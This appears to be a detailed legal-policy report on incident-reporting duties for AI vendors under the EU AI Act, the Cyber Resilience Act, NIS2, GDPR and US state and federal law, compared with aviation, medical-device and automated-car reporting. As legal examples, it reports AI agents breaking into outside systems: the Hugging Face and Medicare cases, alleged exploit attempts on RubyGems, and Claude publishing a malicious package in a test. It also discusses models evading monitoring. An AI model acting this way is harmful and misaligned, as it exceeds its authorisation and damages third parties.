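Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, the provider must also report to national authorities. Reports are due "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty, so the AI Office need not apply the guidance's large-scale test. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission has published a separate template for these reports and has stated that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

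Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets the deadlines that the Act lacks. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, a category the Act does not list, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| What happened | Article 73 deadline | Code of practice deadline |
|---|---|---|
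| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of people's rights across member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, the period for filing an initial report starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

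Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment to report serious incidents, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that refuse to sign the code must still report. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. It is less clear whether a signatory breaks the law by failing to report a cybersecurity breach that causes none of the Act's four harms. The code treats such a breach as reportable, but a voluntary code cannot extend the definition in Article 3(49).

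### What applies now

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but left the reporting duty for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting for models with systemic risk, Article 55(1)(c) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting for high-risk systems, Article 73 | 2 August 2026, on paper |
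| Main high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Main high-risk rules for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 is in force. Pustozerova and colleagues and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* both give August 2026 as its starting date. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but this doesn't affect Article 73, which is in Chapter IX.

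However, Article 73 probably binds almost nobody yet. The postponed sections include nearly all of Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reads this as an exemption from the high-risk requirements, but the text exempts these systems from "this Regulation", which would include Article 73. A recruitment tool launched today would then stay outside Article 73 until its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. A court could disagree with this reading, but for now the useful reporting duty is the one for general-purpose models.

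### What the AI Office receives and can enforce

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered.

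The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that providers build on their own models. If one of these systems is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. The office can inspect the provider's premises and order it to keep documents.

A vendor that intentionally or negligently fails to report an incident involving a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Suppose disclosure would cost this vendor €50 million. In the simple model of silence, the vendor would need to face a 77% chance of exposure before it reported if the fine were €15 million, but only about 8% if the fine were €600 million. If the vendor thinks there is an even chance that the AI Office would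 class the incident as serious, the 8% threshold rises to 14%.

Article 99(4) sets the maximum fine for breaches of many duties concerning high-risk systems, but it does not list Article 73's duty to report incidents, so member states decide the penalty for failing to report. Where the AI Office is responsible, Article 75c allows that maximum fine for breaches of any applicable provision, including those Article 99(4) omits. If OpenAI built a high-risk system on its own model and hid an incident, it could face a fine of 3% of turnover. A start-up that built the same system on OpenAI's model would face whatever penalty its national law provided. In both cases, the authority must consider whether the company reported the infringement itself, which gives a vendor that missed the deadline some reason to come forward.

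No count of reports under the Act appears to be public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, so the AI Office may not know the number of incidents either. The newsletter also summarises an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare.

Three OpenAI cases give some idea of what reaches the AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not its agents' use of the German wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company also made no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May 2026 and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and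 retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. The article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, although its headline presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules. If the researchers were right but the attempts failed, OpenAI may have had no duty to report them.

### Three cases under the Act

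Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report the Claude Code sandbox bypass, a flaw that could have let stolen data leave a user's computer. Nobody has confirmed that an attacker used it, so there is no confirmed harm to meet the definition. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches does not apply either, because a flaw is not a breach.

The Act might have required Anthropic to report the bypass if an attacker had used it to steal a large amount of personal data. The faulty sandbox was ordinary software around the model, but the theft would also have involved the model if a prompt injection had made it read the data. Anthropic would still have had to learn of the theft, which would have happened on a customer's computer.

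The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit logs is harder to classify. An incomplete log injures nobody and damages no property. But the Act covers harm that a malfunction causes indirectly, and a hospital that must record who reads patients' files might have breached data protection law because Copilot left entries out. Microsoft could answer that no one has shown an infringement, let alone one on a large scale. On the known facts, it probably had no duty to report, though this depends on how the Commission and the courts interpret the third harm.

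Copilot also shows that the company that knows about a flaw may not be the one with a duty to report it. Microsoft knew about the flaw, but Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so any duty under Article 55 would have been OpenAI's. Article 73 could cover Microsoft only if Copilot were high-risk, and an office assistant that summarises files normally would not be. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough to keep a multi-purpose product out of that category under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. Copilot could become high-risk if, for example, Microsoft's marketing showed it ranking job applicants.

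If the Medicare portal had belonged to an agency in the EU, the break-in could have infringed patients' right to data protection, provided the data identified them. If the data contained only statistics, the incident might not have matched any of the four harms, because copying non-public data and leaving a small file on a server neither disrupts critical infrastructure nor seriously harms property. The incident fits the code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much better, as long as the AI Office considers it serious.

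OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so a five-day deadline would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before the company wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, and neither Article 55 nor the code's incident commitment requires the vendor to tell the victim. The victim would have depended on the authorities to pass on the warning.

OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and the agent was running internally. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers make this argument about the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that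 escape from testing.

There are also good arguments that the Act covers these incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real government website is clearly acting outside the laboratory, though its developers may not have intended a real-world test. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release fell under the Act. The exemption also would not apply if the model was already on the market. But until the Commission or a court decides, a vendor can plausibly claim that the Act does not cover the agent incidents that most need reporting.

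### Is the threshold too high?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The main objection to the threshold for a "serious incident" is that it depends partly on luck. If an agent breaks into two companies in the same way and finds patient records at one and an empty folder at the other, only the first break-in is likely to qualify. Both show the same weakness in the vendor's controls, and a regulator trying to prevent a third break-in would want to know about both.

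Vendors have a reasonable case against simply lowering the threshold. Anthropic's wider search of its old logs flagged 9.2 million records but found only four break-ins. If every suspicious record were reportable, the AI Office would receive more reports than it could handle. Companies also need to know in advance what to report, and DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The objection that reports could help attackers is weaker, since the Act requires authorities to keep the information confidential.

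The complaint about vagueness is a reason to set a clearer threshold, but not necessarily a high one. "Unauthorised access to another organisation's system" is easier to recognise than an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and an engineer can often check it from the logs on the day of the break-in. This threshold would cover the Medicare case whatever data the agent took, and would exclude most of the records that Anthropic flagged. It would also exclude the Claude Code and Copilot flaws, because incident rules are unsuitable for vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited.

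## What cybersecurity law and US AI law require vendors to report

The EU has a separate law for software security, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but vendors have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026.

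### What starts the 24-hour deadline

Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires vendors to report any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission. One such attack is enough to require a report, but vendors do not have to report a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, however dangerous it is.

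Vendors must also report "severe incidents". The threshold is lower than for a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because nobody needs to have been harmed. An incident is severe if it could weaken a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. The compromised version of Amazon's coding extension would probably have qualified even if its malicious instructions had never run.

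| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the vendor becomes aware | 24 hours after the vendor becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware | 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

In the early warning, the vendor only has to indicate that it is dealing with a reportable event and name the EU countries where the product is available, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The final report on an exploited flaw is due only after the vendor has a fix or workaround, so a vendor that never produces one never has to send the report. The authorities can still ask for interim reports.

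Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission's non-binding guidance interprets "becoming aware" in line with existing data breach rules. Under those rules, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain a breach has occurred, so it can investigate briefly before the reporting period starts. A vendor that does not look for attacks may never become aware of one.

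### Who receives the report

The vendor sends the report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the vendor makes its security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

The vendor must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how to protect themselves if they need to act. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice, but the CSIRT may inform users itself if the vendor is too slow. Neither reporting duty in the AI Act requires such a notice to users. The general public may still hear nothing, although the CSIRT can publicise a severe incident, or make the vendor do so, if disclosure is in the public interest.

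A vendor cannot postpone its own report. It can ask the CSIRT to delay passing the report to other countries, and the CSIRT may agree on justified cybersecurity grounds, for example while a researcher and the vendor are coordinating disclosure. ENISA itself may at first receive only an outline if the vendor indicates one of three things:

- attackers are known to have exploited the flaw only in the country receiving the report
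- sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests
- sharing the details would create an imminent high security risk.

These exceptions are sensible because a collection of reports on unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers. But they could leave other countries unaware of an attack that is about to reach them. A CSIRT that withholds a report must therefore justify the decision to ENISA and say when it will share it. The Commission must assess by September 2028 whether such delays are undermining the system.

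### The first months of ENISA's platform

Vendors file these reports through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which opened on the day the duty began. ENISA published the platform's address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026).

According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, the platform was available only in English, and vendors had to enter every report by hand. It also did not accept voluntary reports, so a researcher who found evidence of an attack had to contact a CSIRT directly.

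The platform also tracked lateness poorly. It launched without the field that records when a vendor became aware of a problem, and authorities need that time to calculate the notification delay. Its reminder for the 72-hour notification appeared 48 hours after the early warning, so a vendor that sent its early warning five days late would have seen a normal countdown. In October ENISA was planning to base the countdown on the time of awareness, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November.

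No count of the reports received appears to be public. ENISA's first trend report is due by September 2028, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether AI vendors are using the platform.

Vendors may also face little penalty for missing a deadline at present. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but as written, its article on fines applies only from December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty starts. A vendor with a turnover of €20 billion could then be fined up to €500 million. If disclosure would cost that vendor €50 million, a chance of exposure of about 9% would be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. Without a fine, the simple model of silence predicts no reports, though many companies comply for other reasons, such as contracts with customers.

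### Installed agents and hosted assistants

The Act applies to software that runs on the user's side, so it probably covers Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which people install on their own computers. Codex is open source, but Orrick notes that free software can still count as a commercial product if the company uses it to make money from other services. The Act generally doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a web browser, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance.

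The boundary is less clear when a vendor offers both an installed product and a hosted service. Remote servers count as part of an installed product if the vendor is responsible for their software and the product could not perform one of its functions without them. The Act gives the example of a phone app that needs access to the vendor's database. By the same reasoning, the servers behind the ChatGPT phone app could be covered, though the ChatGPT website alone would not be. Most large AI vendors offer apps, so purely hosted assistants may be less common than they seem.

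If a start-up sells an installed coding assistant that sends requests to Anthropic's servers, however, those servers are not part of the start-up's product, because the start-up neither developed them nor is responsible for them. Similarly, a vendor that uses an outside software library has to report a flaw in the library only if attackers have exploited it in the vendor's own product. Otherwise, the vendor must still deal with the flaw and normally tell the library's maintainers.

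The guidance also excludes a vendor's internal systems, such as those it uses to build software and distribute updates. For the same reason, it would probably exclude an environment where a vendor trains or tests agents.

### A duty to publish fixed flaws

Annex I of the Act contains the EU's most direct rule against silent patches. Once a security update is available, the vendor must publicly disclose the flaw that the update fixes. The notice must describe the flaw and its severity, identify the affected product and help users fix the problem. The rule applies whether or not anyone exploited the flaw, and even if the vendor's own staff found it.

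Vendors may delay the notice in "duly justified cases" if they think publication would create more risk than benefit, but only until users have had a chance to apply the fix. The Act sets no limit in days. For a coding assistant that updates itself by default, a delay of a few weeks might be reasonable to protect companies that test each version before installing it. A delay of four months, like the one before Anthropic's record of the fake-address flaw, would be much harder to justify.

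Annex I also requires vendors to ship security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, and to send an advisory message with them. An unlabeled security fix among 38 changelog entries would probably not meet this standard.

The publication duty starts on 11 December 2027. Under Article 69, it applies to a product placed on the market before that date only if the vendor later makes a "substantial modification". Orrick explains that a new version of existing software counts as a new product only if it meets this test, so a vendor could argue that its 2026 coding assistant remains exempt after dozens of updates.

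Vendors of AI agents may not be able to rely on that argument for long. An update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or creates security risks that the vendor had not assessed. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of adding connections that outsiders can reach, and coding agents often gain such features. The reporting duty in Article 14 has no exemption for older products.

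### Hosted services under NIS2 and the GDPR

Two other EU laws cover some of what the CRA leaves out. NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of important services, applies to cloud services run by medium-sized and large companies, so it probably covers many hosted assistants. A provider must report an incident that has a significant impact on its service. It has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send them a fuller notification, and its final report is due a month after that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the provider, or considerable damage to others. NIS2 does not require a provider to publish a flaw it has quietly fixed.

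The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a security failure exposes, alters or destroys personal data. The company that decides how the data is used has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. An AI vendor that only processes data for a business customer must tell the customer, and the customer tells the authority. If a prompt injection made a hosted assistant leak a bank's customer records, the vendor would have to notify the bank.

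In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. It would build on the CRA's reporting platform. Companies still had separate reporting duties under these laws when the CRA's reporting duties began. In *Four clocks, one incident* (August 2026), Chatzitheodorou warned that one incident in medical software could start four EU reporting deadlines at once.

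### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require reports of incidents involving the most capable AI models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

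The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was deliberately testing for this behaviour.

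Only the last category can apply before any harm has occurred. Even the theft of an entire model is reportable under the first category only if someone dies or is injured as a result, while the EU's code of practice treats such a theft as reportable regardless of the consequences.

Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under the law if they don't. If an incident would cost a large developer $50 million whether the developer disclosed it or someone else exposed it, a $1 million fine makes disclosure cheaper only if the chance of exposure is more than 98%.

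New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, at 72 hours, and higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original 2025 version would have covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments largely replaced that definition with California's, so the New York law will cover little more than California's does.

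### Federal rules

No US federal law requires all AI vendors to report security incidents, and the frontier AI bills that members of Congress proposed in late 2026 have not become law. Two broader rules can apply to some vendors.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. The proposal covers parts of the information technology sector, so it could include large AI vendors, but the company that suffered the incident would be the one required to report it.

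The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay. This is the only federal duty covered here that produces a prompt public notice. But a flaw that endangers thousands of users may make little difference to the value of a company as large as Microsoft.

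| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, Article 14 | Exploited flaw or severe incident in a product | 24 hours, then 72 hours | CSIRT, ENISA and affected users | Only if an authority or the vendor decides | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, from December 2027 |
| CRA, Annex I | Fixed flaw, from December 2027 | Once an update is available, with limited delay | Public | Yes | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
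| NIS2 | Significant incident in a covered service | 24 hours, then 72 hours | CSIRT or national authority | Not normally | Set nationally; the limit must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important entities |
| GDPR | Personal data breach that creates a risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and people at high risk | Not normally | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if there is imminent danger | Annual anonymised summary | $1 million per violation |
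| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, from 2027 | 72 hours | State of New York | Not for individual reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US critical infrastructure law | Substantial cyber incident, once the rule is in force | 72 hours | CISA | Anonymised summaries | No set fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |
| SEC rule | Material incident at a listed company | 4 business days after deciding it is material | Public | Yes | No single cap |

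### The three cases again

The CRA's publication duty was written for flaws like the Claude Code sandbox bypass. Without evidence of an attack, Anthropic would not have to report the bypass under Article 14 even today. Shipping a faulty sandbox is probably not a severe incident in itself, because then almost every serious flaw would be one, and the separate rule for exploited vulnerabilities would serve little purpose. If Annex I had applied, Anthropic would have had to disclose the flaw once version 2.1.88 was available, subject only to a justified delay. A publicly viewable code change would not have been enough. None of the US rules would have required a notice.

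The CRA might also have required a notice about Copilot's missing audit-log entries if customers used Copilot through installed Office programs, because Microsoft's servers could then count as part of those products. The weakness had actually caused entries to go missing, and a log that shows who opened confidential files is arguably an important function. Microsoft could reply that the files were no less protected. If the authorities rejected that argument, Microsoft would have to tell affected users, as the researcher wanted. The GDPR and NIS2 would probably not apply without evidence that someone had misused the gap or that it had caused considerable damage.

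The Medicare breach fits these rules worst. Even if the portal had belonged to an agency in the EU, the CRA would not have covered the break-in, because the agent was running inside OpenAI and the flaw was in the agency's own website. NIS2 and the GDPR could have required the agency to report, but it did not know about the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it. SB 53 applies to OpenAI, but the break-in killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. There is also no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring. The SEC's definition covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it would not cover a break-in to another organization's systems.

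### Too many reports and too few

These laws mostly require reports from the victim of an attack or the maker of a faulty product. A vendor whose agent attacks someone else may be neither. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an Anthropic test in which Claude published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Anthropic had not put the package on the market as a product, so the CRA would not have required it to warn the machines' owners. SB 53 would have required a report only if the consequences had been far worse or the model had also deceived Anthropic. The cybersecurity breach category in the EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering such cases.

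When one of these laws applies to an incident, others often do too. If attackers used a flaw in an installed assistant to steal personal data from its vendor's servers, the vendor could owe reports under the CRA, NIS2 and the GDPR within three days, and possibly another under the AI Act. ENISA's platform lets vendors file one CRA report instead of notifying each country separately, but it does not yet combine the reports required by different laws.

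Companies and their lawyers complain about the work involved. The law firm Faegre Drinker calls the CRA's obligations much broader than those in US law and says they require separate processes. Chatzitheodorou is more worried about consistency than deadlines, because authorities may treat the first report as the official version and judge every later statement against it. That could lead a vendor's lawyers to remove anything uncertain from the early warning, although a report due within 24 hours is likely to contain uncertain information.

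The CRA partly answers this concern by stating that reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability. It also exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. But it does not guarantee that nobody will use a report's contents against the vendor. A single form with shared definitions, which vendors could correct without penalty as they learned more, would save more work than longer deadlines and stop authorities from counting one incident several times.

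## Results of reporting systems in aviation, medicine and road transport

Reporting rules for AI are too new to have measurable results. By November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted any for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Older systems can show what makes people report. US aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, makers of medical devices have had to report failures to US regulators since 1984, and operators of driverless cars have had to report crashes since 2021.

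### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

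The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It asked NASA to run the system because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Anyone can report an actual or potential safety problem. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form bearing the reporter's name, as a dated receipt, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.

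The reporter also gets limited immunity. In the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency promises not to use these reports to enforce its rules. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence to fly
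- the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

The words "should have" prevent a pilot from gaining time by failing to check, which is usually possible when a deadline starts at awareness. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names included.

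In the economic models of silence, this arrangement brings the cost of disclosure (D) close to zero but keeps the penalty for silence. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude and doesn't report it risks a suspension if a controller noticed. Reporting an honest mistake carries almost no risk, so she gains by reporting even when discovery is unlikely.

### Two million reports and no reporting rate

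NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days of ASRS and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the count depends partly on how much people fly.

The evidence that ASRS makes flying safer consists mostly of examples. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that could be hard for pilots to see in bad weather. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, about one for every 280 reports, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

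Nobody can calculate the reporting rate, because nobody knows how many unsafe events occur. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also states that the agency does not verify the reports. Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's voluntary programme for smaller operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the end of winter weather, safer flying and a drop in participation among the possible explanations.

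The best measure of how completely aviation incidents are reported comes from collisions with birds and other animals. A study by Dolbeer, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten secondary sources supplemented the main one. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The rate may be so high because a bird often leaves a dent or a carcass and nobody blames the pilot for the collision, but the study did not test that explanation.

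Even a well-used system can fail if the recipient does nothing with the reports. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found records of 15,214 earlier events in which helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. FlightGlobal reports that the records came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

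NTSB investigators found that the FAA's failure to review available data was part of the probable cause. The board also heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The true number of close calls may therefore have been even higher.

### Compulsory and voluntary reports in Europe

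The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aviation staff must report the events on an official list, normally within 72 hours, and may report anything else that worries them. Airlines and other employers pass the reports to national authorities, which send them to a central European database. The regulation covers events that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrects the cause, so it includes many near misses that the AI Act leaves out.

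An earlier EU directive required mandatory reporting systems but not voluntary ones. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) reports that staff feared the consequences of reporting under that directive. The regulation therefore protects them under a principle called "just culture". Employers may not punish staff for reported honest mistakes but can still act against gross negligence and deliberate violations. The databases must not contain reporters' names.

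Some governments had also held back data because they feared others would use it to compare safety records. The regulation's preamble now rules out using the exchanged data to make such comparisons or to assign blame. That may encourage reporting, but a similar rule for AI would deprive customers of the comparison they need when choosing between vendors.

The European database held 953,633 reports by the end of 2014, before the regulation applied, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*. The European Commission (2020) credits the regulation with increasing the number of reports and making them more complete. This is limited evidence of the regulation's effect, because the Commission was assessing a law it had proposed, and a longer list of reportable events and growing air traffic would have raised the count even if people were no more willing to report.

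### Medical devices

Medical device makers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any death or serious injury that their product may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. They normally have 30 days to report. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database, and a report does not count as an admission of fault.

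The manufacturer of a medical device often learns of a failure only if a hospital reports it. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely it was to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to today's rate, but it shows how much a regulator can miss when it relies on manufacturers alone. Manufacturers still supply about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite.

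In a 2025 BMJ study, Everhart and colleagues measured how promptly manufacturers submitted more than 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days of when the manufacturer said it learned of the event, 4.5% arrived after that but within six months, and 9% arrived later. The rest had no usable date. The data exclude unreported events, and the timings rely on the dates manufacturers supplied.

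For about two decades, the FDA kept many reports out of public view. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, and it left those summaries out of MAUDE. In 2019, the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in Kaiser Health News that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the summaries since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE listed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions.

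The programme had the sensible purpose of sparing FDA analysts from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, but a surgeon who searched MAUDE would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data. Its replacement still accepts summaries, but only of malfunctions, and the FDA publishes them in MAUDE. Doctors were misinformed under the old programme even though manufacturers had concealed nothing from the FDA. Confidential reports under the AI Act could leave AI vendors' customers misinformed in the same way.

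### Crashes of automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A crash can count if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver shortly before impact.

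Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days. An amendment in June 2025 extended the first deadline to five days. It also ended the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed. Reported crashes could therefore fall after that date even if the cars had not become safer.

Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first figures, published in June 2022. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some competitors learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Many readers nevertheless took the figures as evidence that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. Even Tesla doesn't learn of many crashes, so it cannot report them under the order. NHTSA explained in 2024 that Tesla mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and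 that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in one million. The second company has five times as many crashes per mile, even though it reports a quarter as many in total. Comparing these rates could still be misleading if the first company drove mostly on motorways and the second in city centres, where minor collisions are more common.

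Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA's rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One insisted that a problem had nothing to do with safety, then recalled its cars for that problem. Precise wording can leave gaps too. Kesari found that under state breach-notification laws that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key.

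### What Cruise left out

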